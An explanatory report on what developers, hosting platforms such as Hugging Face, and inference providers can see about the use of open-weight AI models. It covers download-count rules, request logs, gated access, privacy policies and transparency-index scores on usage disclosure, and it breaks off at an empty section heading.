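# Monitoring the use of open-weight AI models: developers, hosting platforms and user privacy

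## What does a developer stop seeing once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer, which trained the model and published its weights, usually receives no data afterwards about who runs it or for what. Supporters of open release often count this as a gain for users' privacy, while people who worry about misuse count it as a loss of oversight. Several of the companies and programs between the developer and the user can keep their own records, so how much data is missing depends on them.

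### Weights, inference and access

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic on it with a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running many examples through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs are what the developer wants. After that, the weights are just data in files. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta's engineers reduced that to under 20 gigabytes, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

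Inference, which means running a trained model on an input, happens on whatever computer holds the model's weights in memory. Whoever controls that computer can read the inputs and outputs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models on computers they control. People reach these models through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every prompt therefore passes through the developer's service, where the developer can log it and link it to an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that such a provider can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests and block accounts that misuse the model. It adds that the provider still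 sees little of what people do with the answers. For instance, a firm that builds a tutoring app on an API may send the developer its pupils' questions but not their ages or marks.

A developer does not have even this partial view of downloaded copies. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, so that people could download, inspect and modify it instead of reaching it only through Meta's products or API. Meta can still monitor the copies it runs itself, but not those on other people's computers.

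### From the developer to the end user

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a clear example because OpenAI does not offer them in ChatGPT or through its own API, so it hosts no version whose traffic it could monitor. It released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence and a usage policy on 5 August 2025, the same date as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

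OpenAI uploads the files to Hugging Face, a hosting platform, which stores model files and serves them for download. At this point OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model but nothing about its future users. When somebody requests the files, the request goes to Hugging Face's servers, which can log it. The platform does not see what happens on the user's machine afterwards. If the user instead runs the model through Hugging Face's own inference services, which OpenAI's help page mentions as an option, Hugging Face handles every prompt.

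To run an open-weight model, the user needs a program that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic. OpenAI names vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp as common choices. The program handles every prompt and answer in readable form. Whether any of that text leaves the machine depends on the program's design and the user's settings. OpenAI refers questions about these programs to the projects that maintain them.

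Who owns the hardware that an open-weight model runs on depends partly on the model's size. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. A laptop can run the smaller one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, even at reduced numerical precision, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, excluding servers. It puts the minimum for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 at $256,000. Few private users will spend that much, so many people who use the largest open-weight models run them on someone else's hardware.

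A user can use an open-weight model on another company's hardware in two ways. The first way is to rent a machine from a cloud company and install everything on it. The cloud company knows who the customer is, what hardware they rent and for how many hours. The prompts pass through its equipment, but reading them is not part of the service. The second way is to use an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The provider routinely receives the prompts, along with the customer's account and the name of the model, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

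The end user may be different from the organization running the model. For example, an insurer might run gpt-oss behind the chat window on its website. The insurer can read its customers' messages, and the customers may not know which model is answering them. OpenAI and Hugging Face may never learn that the chat window exists.

OpenAI says on the same help page that it gets none of the data that people send to copies they host themselves, except when they choose to share data with it or use one of its managed hosting partners. It does not spell out there what it receives through those partners, so the assurance is firmest for people who run the model themselves. OpenAI also offers a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, and it invites discussion on the model's Hugging Face pages and bug reports on its code. These channels all depend on somebody choosing to write in, which a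 person misusing the model has no reason to do.

### Download records, telemetry and usage data

Arguments about monitoring often go wrong by confusing three kinds of data that arise between the developer and the user. To see the difference, suppose a bookkeeper at a small clinic downloads gpt-oss-20b and uses it to answer letters about unpaid bills.

- The **download record** is what the hosting platform's servers log about the request for the files: at 9.14 a certain account, at a certain internet address, fetched the weights of gpt-oss-20b.
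- **Telemetry** is data that software sends automatically from a user's machine to its maker. The program in which the bookkeeper runs the model might report that version 2.3 has started on a Windows computer.
- **Usage data** are data about the running of the model: the patient's letter, the drafted reply, or the fact that the bookkeeper ran forty such queries before lunch.

A download record doesn't show that anyone used the model, since many people download one and never open it. Someone can also use a model without a download record that points to them, as when a colleague copies the files onto the clinic's second computer from a memory stick. Telemetry can overlap with usage data, because a program could in principle report how many queries it has handled, or even their text, but many telemetry reports would contain neither. OpenAI's assurance covers usage data, meaning the data that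 people send to the model, but not what Hugging Face logs or what the bookkeeper's program may report to its makers.

### Two properties from 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives an early and careful statement of the idea that users gain privacy when developers can't see how their models are used. The position paper has 25 authors, including staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. It lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: access is broader, users can customise the model more freely, they can run and adapt it on their own hardware, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use.

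People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't have to send data to the developer or share sensitive material with third parties, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where inference can happen: the user's own machine or cluster, a general cloud service, or a platform dedicated to hosting models. In all three, they write, developers "do not observe inference by default".

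A developer's inability to see how its model is used does not guarantee users' privacy. When the clinic runs the model on its own computer, the developer sees nothing and, telemetry aside, neither does anyone else. If the clinic moves to an inference provider, the developer still sees nothing, but another company now holds the patients' letters. So even when a developer truthfully says it receives no data, users learn little about who does. Kapoor and colleagues come close to making this point when they observe that dedicated hosts know which models their customers use, and that developers might arrange some monitoring with them. Such an arrangement would let developers see some of this use again, but it would reduce the privacy of users who may have thought that choosing an open model kept them from being monitored.

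Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. A company that publishes weights therefore has a commercial reason to want usage data, apart from safety.

The US government made the same two points a few months later. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what their users do. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for the report, and NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments for it. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted, or ever would be, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

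People who run an open model on a local machine or a rented cloud service avoid sharing data with the model's developers, as NTIA wrote in the body of its report. In its summary, the agency made the broader claim that open models let people avoid sharing data with third parties. That claim does not hold in general, because a cloud company is itself a third party.

The agency also noted that a model can be released without a hosting platform. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No single company's servers handle all the downloads, so no company has a complete log of them. Even when a platform does host the files, people who have them can share them in other ways.

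### What developers say now

The position had hardly changed two years later, in November 2026, when Tse and colleagues listed the loss of visibility among the risks of open release. They say the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. At least one developer that publishes its models' weights, Z.AI, maker of the GLM models, has publicly endorsed this account.

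The same paper also claims that monitoring of open-weight models after release "remains methodologically underdeveloped, a gap acknowledged by developers themselves". For the acknowledgement, it cites version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its most capable models. Meta's wording is weaker than the paper's claim. In a section on future research, Meta says that the field needs more work on measuring and managing risk, and it promises to keep working on, among other things, "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models". That sentence does not mention open weights, and Meta does not call existing methods underdeveloped, though its promise of better ones suggests that it finds them lacking.

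The reference would have fitted the previous version better. In February 2025 Meta (2025) promised "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring of open source AI models". Version 2 changed "post-release" to "post-deployment" and removed the mention of open source models. Meta's list of key changes does not include this edit. One innocent explanation is that Meta broadened the wording because it presented version 2 as a set of standards for open, API and closed deployments.

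Monitoring methods are immature for AI systems of every kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST and found that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. But "underdeveloped methods" slightly misdescribes the problem with open weights, because better methods only help a company that has logs to analyse, and the developer of an open-weight model has none. Meta's commitments reflect this. It undertakes to watch for malicious cyber use "across our products", where it runs the models itself. The safeguards it lists for models capable in that field include abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging, all of which need someone in charge of the service.

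OpenAI cannot tell who is using the model. It has none of the bookkeeper's prompts and may never learn that the clinic exists. Hugging Face, however, handled the clinic's download and could log the time, the file and the account or IP address behind the request.

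## What does a hosting platform record when a model is downloaded, and who can see it?

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. It shows the public a download count for each one and sells more detailed records to the model's publisher, meaning the account that uploaded the files. The publisher of a well-known model is usually its developer, but other people can upload copies and derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise changing another model. The download counts and the detailed records are both based on the requests that users' computers send for the files.

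### One download, request by request

Hugging Face stores a model in a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The weights of a large model usually fill several files. The repository also contains small text files such as config.json, which describes the model's structure so that a program can load it.

Suppose the bookkeeper at the clinic downloads gpt-oss-20b. The bookkeeper's browser, or a program on the clinic's computer, requests the files over HTTP, the protocol computers use to fetch web pages and files. Each request has a method, such as GET, which asks for the file itself, or HEAD, which asks only for details like the file's size. The request also gives the file's path and normally includes a User-Agent header, a short text that identifies the software making the request. If the bookkeeper has logged in, a cookie or an access token links the request to an account.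 Hugging Face's server also receives the IP address, the number that identifies the internet connection, because it needs an address to reply to.

Hugging Face can work out roughly where a connection is from its IP address. It cannot see who is using the computer, and everyone in the clinic may share one address.

The server answers each request with a three-digit status code. A 200 means the file follows, and a 206 means only part of it does, as when a program fetches a large file in pieces. Codes 302 and 307 redirect the program to another address, and 304 means the copy it already has is still current. One download can involve a dozen or more requests, so Hugging Face needs a rule for counting downloads from these requests.

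Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. *Models Download Stats*, the page that sets out the counting rules, states that "no information is sent from the user" for this purpose. This means that counting needs no message beyond the download request itself, but Hugging Face still receives an IP address with that request.

### Which requests count as a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting only requests for certain files, which it calls query files. If it counted requests for every file, a model whose weights fill 30 files would gain at least 30 downloads each time somebody fetched it. The default query files are config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml, but a library (a software package for loading and running particular kinds of model) can have its own rule. For NVIDIA's NeMo library, Hugging Face counts requests for any file whose name ends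 in .nemo. The code for most of these exceptions is public, and makers of other libraries can propose new ones.

A repository that contains none of the expected files can register no downloads. One publisher described this problem in a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*. People were downloading the model through Git, a tool for copying whole repositories, and through Hugging Face's Python library, but neither kind of download was counted. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and Hugging Face counted requests for that file.

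Hugging Face counts both GET and HEAD requests for a query file as downloads. It does not say why it includes HEAD requests, which transfer no file. One plausible reason is that many programs keep a copy of a model on disk and send a HEAD request to check that it is current before loading it. Counting HEAD requests captures some of these repeat visits as well as first-time downloads. Read literally, the rule also counts two downloads when a program sends a HEAD request for config.json and then a GET request for the same file. The count therefore measures requests for query files, and how well it reflects use is a separate question.

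Hugging Face makes an exception for GGUF, a file format that packs everything a program needs to run a model into a single file. Because the format is not tied to one library, there is no library-specific query file to count, so Hugging Face counts requests for every GGUF file. Publishers often offer a model at several levels of compression, each as a separate GGUF file, so a user who copies a whole repository of ten such files adds ten downloads. Hugging Face acknowledges the double counting but says that most people take only one file.

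The other exception is diffusers, a library for models that generate images. These models have several components, and the library starts by reading an index file called model_index.json. Hugging Face counts requests for that file. It also counts requests for weights files in the repository's top folder, because users of some image-generation programs download those by hand without requesting the index. It doesn't count weights files in subfolders, because the library fetches them after reading the index and counting them would record the same download again.

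*Models Download Stats* described these rules in 2024, and they still seem to apply. In June 2026, a participant in another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), summarised the then-current documentation. The summary included the same default query file, the same treatment of GET and HEAD requests, and special handling for GGUF and diffusers.

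Hugging Face uses a different rule for datasets, the collections of examples used to train and test models. According to *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts all the files that one IP address requests from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. Until September 2024, it counted a download only when someone loaded a dataset through its Python library, so it missed people who fetched the files by hand.

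The five-minute rule removes many repeat counts, but it treats each IP address as one person. Two employees of the clinic who fetched the same dataset three minutes apart would count once. Someone on a slow connection whose requests were spread over an hour could presumably count several times. Hugging Face says that this method involves "no need to collect any user information", although it has to compare IP addresses to apply the rule. Its documentation describes no such grouping for models, so equal download counts for a model and a dataset don't necessarily mean that similar numbers of people downloaded them.

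### What the public and the publisher can see

Hugging Face gives different people different parts of this information.

| Record | Who can see it | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public counter | Anyone | Downloads of a model over the last 30 days; an all-time total through the platform's programming interface | Any breakdown by day, place or person |
| Daily figures in Publisher Analytics | Publishers on Team and Enterprise plans | Type and name of each repository, cumulative total, date, downloads that day | Who downloaded, where, and how many different people |
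| Request-level log | Publishers that buy an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan | `timestamp`, `status`, `method`, `repoName`, `repoType`, `hashedUserId`, `hashedIp`, `country`, `region`, `userAgent` | Names, email addresses, raw IP addresses, and which file the request was for |
| Download Analytics | Admins of the organisation whose members download; individual users for their own account | Total data downloaded by each member, and date of the last download | Which repositories, versions or files |
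| Access report for a gated model | The model's publisher | Username, full name, email address, status of the request, times of request and review | Whether the person went on to download anything |

Even the public download counts are not fully reliable. The person who started the June 2026 forum thread recorded all-time totals daily and noticed that some fell. The total for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, fell 8.6% between 8 and 13 June, from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell 10.4% over the same period. A correct running total can't fall, so Hugging Face must have been revising or miscalculating something. Someone replied in the thread that this was a known issue that "the team is working on", but didn't give the cause.

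Publishers that pay for a Team or Enterprise plan can see daily download counts for their own models. The sample data in Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* list four downloads of a model called CodeBERTa-small-v1 on 22 January 2021, seven the next day and two the day after. Publishers can export these figures for all their models and datasets as a spreadsheet. A developer could use them to see whether downloads rose after a news story or fell when a rival model came out. The figures don't show how many people downloaded a model, because Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same user.

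### The request-level log

Publishers that want to count the people downloading their models can buy a log from Hugging Face in which each line records one download-related request. They have to load the log into their own systems and do the calculations themselves. Hugging Face says it offers the log only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan because it has to build a custom pipeline for each customer. It sells that plan on one-year contracts, so the typical buyer is a company rather than a hobbyist.

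The record of the clinic's download might show that a GET request for the model openai/gpt-oss-20b arrived at 9.14 in the morning and that the server returned status 200. It would also show which town in Britain the request came from and which version of a Python library sent it. Instead of a name or address, the record would contain a hash, which is a code that a formula produces from the original value. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the input. If the bookkeeper was logged in, the hash stands for the account; otherwise, it stands for the IP address.

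The hashes let a publisher count unique downloaders, which works only if each user's code stays the same for at least the period the publisher is counting. The publisher can therefore also see that whoever downloaded one of its models on Monday downloaded another on Thursday, using different software. Hugging Face calls the log "anonymized", but "pseudonymised" is more exact, because codes replace names but one person's records can still be linked. Whether such data can identify somebody is a separate question.

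Hugging Face decides what counts as a download based on which file was requested, but the ten fields in the exported log do not show which file that was or how much data was sent. The publisher can see that somebody requested something from the repository, but not whether it was a short configuration file or the weights. The method and status code help a little, since a HEAD request cannot have transferred any weights. A developer investigating a suspicious downloader could not be certain from one line of the log that the person had obtained the model.

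The export also covers only repositories that the paying organisation published, so it omits downloads of copies and derivatives that others upload. If a hobbyist compresses gpt-oss-20b into a GGUF file and uploads it under their own account, a log bought by OpenAI would not include downloads of that version, and only the hobbyist could buy those records.

Hugging Face used to describe its practice differently. On its forum, in *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked who was using a model that his team had published. The undated reply, written on Hugging Face's behalf, was: "For privacy reasons, we don't log which specific user is downloading which models." It offered only daily, weekly and monthly totals. Each line of the log that Hugging Face now sells contains the model's name and a code for the user. Even if a code is not a "specific user", Hugging Face has to handle the user's ID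 and the model's name together, at least briefly, to produce it, so the earlier statement is no longer a safe guide to what the platform processes.

A platform can share request data without codes for individuals, as the Python Software Foundation does for PyPI, the service from which programmers download Python packages. The foundation supplies download data to a public dataset that anybody can search for free. According to its *Privacy Notice*, the data it sends are the time and address of the request, technical details of the encryption, the User-Agent and an approximate country. The foundation stores User-Agents only in aggregate. Outsiders cannot follow one downloader through this dataset. Hugging Face's log lets a paying publisher follow individual downloaders of its own models, but outsiders get nothing comparable.

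### What an employer can see

Download Analytics shows an organisation how much its own members download, regardless of who published the files. Hugging Face added the breakdown by member on 21 July 2026 (Hugging Face, *Egress metrics for users and organizations*, 2026).

If the clinic had an organisation account and the bookkeeper belonged to it, the clinic's admin could see how many gigabytes the bookkeeper had downloaded and the date of the most recent download, but not which files they were. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* states that the feature "does not record which specific repositories, revisions, or files were downloaded". A very large total might still suggest that the bookkeeper had downloaded big models or datasets.

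The figures cover only traffic through Hugging Face's content delivery network, a set of servers that sends out copies of files. Hugging Face warns that the figures may rise as late data arrive. They appear to be meant for cost control, because the same page compares the organisation's traffic with its plan's allowance. An employer that wanted to know whether staff were using a banned model would need another source, such as its own network logs.

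### Gated models

A publisher that wants to know who downloads its model can gate it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then log in, open the model's page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher before downloading the files. Gating is off by default, and the publisher turns it on in the model's settings.

The publisher can add its own questions to the form, with text boxes, tick boxes, dates, countries or a list of options. In Hugging Face's sample form, users give their company and country, say whether they want the model for research, education or something else, and promise not to use it commercially. This is one of the few points at which a developer can ask users what they want the model for. However, users only state their intentions before the download, and the documentation does not describe any check that their answers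 are true.

Approval is automatic unless the publisher chooses otherwise. In automatic mode, a user gets the files immediately after agreeing to share the information, so the gate collects contact details without keeping anyone out. In manual mode, the publisher accepts or rejects each request, either personally or with a program that, for instance, approves people who have paid or passed a check on another website. Approval applies to one person at a time, so a university cannot get access for all its researchers with one request.

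The publisher of a gated model can download a report with the username, full name and email address of everyone who has requested access, along with the status and dates of each request. The request-level log contains only codes. Gating is also easier to obtain, because Hugging Face offers it to model authors in general and requires a paid subscription only for managing several gated models as a group. A developer that mainly wants to know who its users are would do better to turn on gating than to buy the log.

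The access report records requests for permission rather than downloads, so it may list people who were approved but never downloaded the files. The publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice, which stops further downloads from that repository but does not affect copies already downloaded. If an approved user uploads a copy to another repository, people can download it there without giving the developer their names, whatever the licence requires of them.

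A publisher can also block users in the European Union, but only if the model is already gated. A publisher might do this because the model's licence forbids distribution there. Hugging Face infers each user's location from their IP address.

Meta is the clearest example of a major developer that gates its models. When it first released Llama 2, it gated the model on Hugging Face but required people to request access on its own website. Approval there did not always carry over to Hugging Face. In the forum thread *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had Meta's approval but still could not open the files. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent, so a person could end up giving their details to Meta twice.

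Meta has also gated newer models, including SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, which pick out objects in images and video, and it rejects some requests for access. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart reported a rejection and asked Meta to reconsider. The post said the user was affiliated with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and wanted the model for academic research on robots that handle objects. It did not mention a reason for the refusal. By appealing this way, the user made public the kind of information that the form would have sent only to Meta.

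### The privacy policy

Publishers see codes or contact details, but Hugging Face's servers receive the original IP addresses and accounts. The company's privacy policy governs what it may do with them. The policy is dated 28 March 2023, according to the page *Hugging Face Privacy Policy* on ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas last captured the policy in October 2026. Under the policy, anyone who uses the platform's services consents to its terms.

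Hugging Face "automatically records" information about a person's use of its services. The clause, which ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data* reproduces, lists the date and location of the session, the IP address, cookie information, and the device, operating system and browser. It does not mention model downloads, but "information about your Use of the Services" is broad enough to include them. ConductAtlas reads the clause as also applying to people who have not logged in.

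The permitted purposes are broad too. Hugging Face may use the information for legal compliance, security, business operations, scientific research "or any other interest reasonably held as legitimate", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Legitimate Interests as Processing Basis*. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts this kind of clause. ConductAtlas notes that a company relying on its legitimate interests must weigh them against the rights of the people concerned.

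Hugging Face may share personal information with other companies in its corporate group, including companies that join through a merger or acquisition. A buyer could therefore gain access to any download records Hugging Face had kept. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Hugging Face may also disclose user information without consent for security and fraud-related purposes. A language model wrote that summary and no person checked it, so it is weaker evidence than the quoted clauses. The same caution applies to ConductAtlas's *Government and Legal Disclosure* (2026), which lists government authorities among the possible recipients but quotes no clause in support. A court can order a company to produce records it holds, whether or not its privacy policy mentions courts.

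The policy sets no retention period for IP addresses, session data or device data. ConductAtlas points out that the GDPR requires companies to tell people how long they keep personal data, or how they decide. Hugging Face keeps the bandwidth figures behind Download Analytics for 90 days. When it passes a user's prompts to an inference provider, it does not store the prompts or the answers, and it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, according to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*. Neither limit covers the request-level log. Once Hugging Face has exported that log, the publisher can keep its copy for as long as its own policies and the law allow.

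Hugging Face's documentation also doesn't explain when the company turns IP addresses and user IDs into codes. If it does so as soon as a request arrives and discards the originals, even Hugging Face may be unable to name the person behind an old download. But if it waits until it prepares an export, it may still hold a readable list of which accounts and addresses downloaded which models. Neither the bookkeeper nor an investigator deciding whether a court order is worth seeking can tell which is true.

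## Do download counts show how a model is used?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores AI developers on 100 disclosures, worth one point each. In early 2024, researchers compiling the index asked BigCode how anyone tracked the use of StarCoder, its open-weight model that writes computer code. BigCode, a research collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, answered with a download count.

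Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) gives BigCode a score of 0 for disclosing how it tracked use on each channel through which it distributed StarCoder. BigCode had answered that Hugging Face shows downloads on every model's page, and that StarCoder had 18,712 in the month to 12 February 2024.

BigCode could have earned the point by saying that nobody monitored the channel, because the rules accepted that admission as well as a description of monitoring. The scorers' explanation, that the answer covered "only the creation of adapted versions of the model", is also odd. A download count doesn't measure that either, since a bookkeeper who downloads gpt-oss-20b to answer letters about unpaid bills has not adapted the model.

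The researchers also asked how outsiders could get access to usage data, meaning prompts and details such as session length. BigCode replied that it had no part in Hugging Face's inference business, so "beyond the download data that is public, there is nothing else to share". The researchers again gave it 0, saying that Hugging Face's privacy policy left the matter unclear. The score looks harsh, since a developer could also earn the point by saying that it did not share usage data, but Hugging Face was one of the three names on the entry. BigCode also wrote in another answer that Hugging Face collects data when people run the model through its inference channel. So Hugging Face did hold usage data about StarCoder, at least for the queries that ran on its own machines.

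BigCode got a point for reporting that 118 Spaces, which are small web applications on Hugging Face, used StarCoder. When asked for a usage report, it quoted an earnings call in which ServiceNow credited a fine-tuned StarCoder with raising its developers' "innovation speed" by 52%. That answer scored 0, although it is arguably the most informative of the answers. It describes a company using the model for a particular purpose, which no one could infer from the figure of 18,712. The entry lists the number of people affected, their industries and their countries only as "Not disclosed".

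### What a full usage report would contain

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on their flagship models, tightened the previous edition's questions and added indicators on usage data and monitoring. Downloads can no longer be counted as usage, because the new rules define usage as the number of queries in a month for each of the top five distribution channels.

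For every indicator, the researchers invented an answer that would earn the point. Together, these answers outline a full usage report from an imaginary developer. The developer handles 50 million queries a month on its largest channel. Every quarter it releases an anonymised dataset that sorts queries into 20 job-related categories, and every month it updates a public dashboard of use by country. It reports that 12% of use comes from consumers and 88% from organisations, and it gives the number of monthly users for its five biggest products.

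Download counts don't show any of this. Most of it requires whoever runs the model to keep logs, and a person or program has to read the prompts to sort them by topic. A developer that fills in the whole report with real figures has therefore reduced its users' privacy somewhat, even if it publishes no names. The rules also let a developer with no usage data say so and earn several of the same points, which is more private.

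Few companies did either. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition set stricter criteria for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues list usage data and the impact of models among the most opaque topics, along with training data and computing power.

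Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics, and they raise the possibility of a policy response. A disclosure law could make a company publish what it knows about the copies of an open-weight model that it runs itself, but the company may have nothing to publish about copies on other people's computers.

### What five developers disclosed

Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight model as their flagship. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta wrote their own transparency reports, while the index team compiled those for DeepSeek and Alibaba from public information (Stanford CRFM, 2025). An empty answer for DeepSeek therefore means that the team found nothing, whereas Meta chose to leave its empty answers blank.

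The table shows each company's total points on nine indicators about use: the channels that give the developer usage data, the number of queries, the classification of queries, use by country, the company's products that run the model, other firms' products that run it, monthly users of the company's products, the split between consumers and organisations, and the largest business customers.

| Developer | Model | Who wrote the report | Points out of nine | Points earned by saying it lacked the data |
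|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 7 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 0 | 0 |

IBM has the highest overall score in the index's history, 95 out of 100. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company states that it has no external usage data for any channel that distributes Granite. That includes IBM's own platform, watsonx.ai, where its terms forbid it to look at usage. The scorers accepted this disclosure, and a transparency index should reward it, but IBM's seven points out of nine don't mean that it knows how people use Granite.

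IBM's answers are not quite consistent. It ranked the inference providers watsonx.ai and Replicate as its leading channels "by tokens consumed" (the fragments of text that a model processes), and said that most use on watsonx.ai is in the United States. Somebody must have seen some totals to make either statement. IBM may distinguish between such totals and records of what customers do, but the index's definition seems wide enough to cover both, since it includes any data that a channel collects and only the developer receives.

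IBM reported "millions" of downloads but said that it had no figures by country, so it didn't get the point for geography. Hugging Face now sells publishers a request-level log that gives the country of each request. IBM could use it to fill that gap for one platform, but the log would show where people download Granite, which isn't necessarily where they use it. IBM added that a large part of its business runs on customers' own premises, where it gets no detailed usage data. Those customers are like the clinic that runs gpt-oss on its own computer.

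AI21 Labs said it has usage data but did not say for which channels. It distributes Jamba through its own platform, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through Hugging Face. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company has Jamba customers in more than 30 countries, and all of its "licensed/SaaS" use comes from businesses (SaaS is software that a company runs for its customers over the internet). This information covers customers who have a contract with AI21 Labs and presumably leaves out anyone who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without contacting the company.

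Meta reported that its assistant, Meta AI, has a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives no point for this figure because Meta did not break it down by app. The figure also covers only people using a service that Meta operates, so it doesn't show how many others run a downloaded copy of Llama 4, or why. Meta did earn a point elsewhere for customer stories, including one about CodeGPT, a coding tool that saved developers more than 30% of their time with a Llama 4 model. These stories describe real use, but Meta decides which ones to publish.

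When scoring DeepSeek on the amount of usage, the index team did much as BigCode had done. It noted that Hugging Face provides the number of downloads, but gave a score of 0 because there was no figure for monthly queries. DeepSeek probably has such a figure for its own chatbot and API, since its website implies that it collects user data from them, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no disclosure of it.

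Alibaba had published more than DeepSeek but scored no better. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* cites over 300 million downloads of the company's Qwen models and more than 100,000 derivatives, but neither figure is a monthly number of queries. It also cites 90,000 business deployments through Model Studio, Alibaba's cloud service, and 200 million users in China of Quark, an assistant app that runs on Qwen 3. Named customers include Xiaomi, which put Qwen into its voice assistant, and the drug company AstraZeneca, which used it in a system that summarises the harmful effects of medicines.

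The figures for Quark and Model Studio reflect use much more closely than a download count does, and both come from services that Alibaba runs. Meta's figure of a billion users and AI21 Labs' information about its customers also reflect use more closely, and they too come from the companies' own services. For copies run elsewhere, the reports contain only download counts, a few chosen customers or nothing.

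### One test against a million users

A model's download count can differ greatly from its actual use. Software teams often test their programs automatically whenever somebody changes the code. Suppose one team's test loads a model and runs 500 times a day, each time on a freshly rented machine with no saved copy of the model. Each run requests the model's config.json file from Hugging Face, so the count rises by 500 × 30 = 15,000 in a month, even though nobody reads the model's answers. If a company downloads the same model once, puts it on its servers and offers a chat service to a million people, the count rises by one.

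A single frequently run test could have produced 15,000 downloads, four fifths of the monthly figure that BigCode reported for StarCoder. The public counter would not have distinguished them from other downloads.

An analyst cannot correct for this by estimating an average number of queries per download without knowing how many of a model's downloaders resemble the company and how many resemble the test. The average depends almost entirely on that mix. If each of the company's million users asks ten questions a month, one download leads to ten million queries a month, while each of the test's downloads leads to perhaps one query.

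Automated downloads also distort rankings. One model might have no users and be downloaded only by the automated test, while 100 companies each download another once in the same month and use it to serve 100 million people in total. The unused model would rank higher, with 150 times as many downloads.

A more ordinary source of error is the cache, the copy of a model that a program keeps on disk. Hugging Face counts a download when the program checks that its copy is current, but if the program is set to work offline, Hugging Face counts only the first download. At most, then, the count reflects how often programs start. A student who restarts an experiment 20 times in an afternoon can add 20 downloads, while a server that starts in January and answers questions until June adds one. Large companies widen the gap between downloads and use because they can download a model once and copy it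 to a thousand machines over their own network.

These effects are large compared with most models' download counts. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, stated that about half of the models on its platform have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The automated test would bring any of them to 200 in under ten hours. The 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of all downloads. People may well use those models heavily, but popular software packages may also load some of them by default, so that every test of a program built on such a package downloads them again. Both probably contribute, but the public figures don't separate them.

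### Downloads from other places

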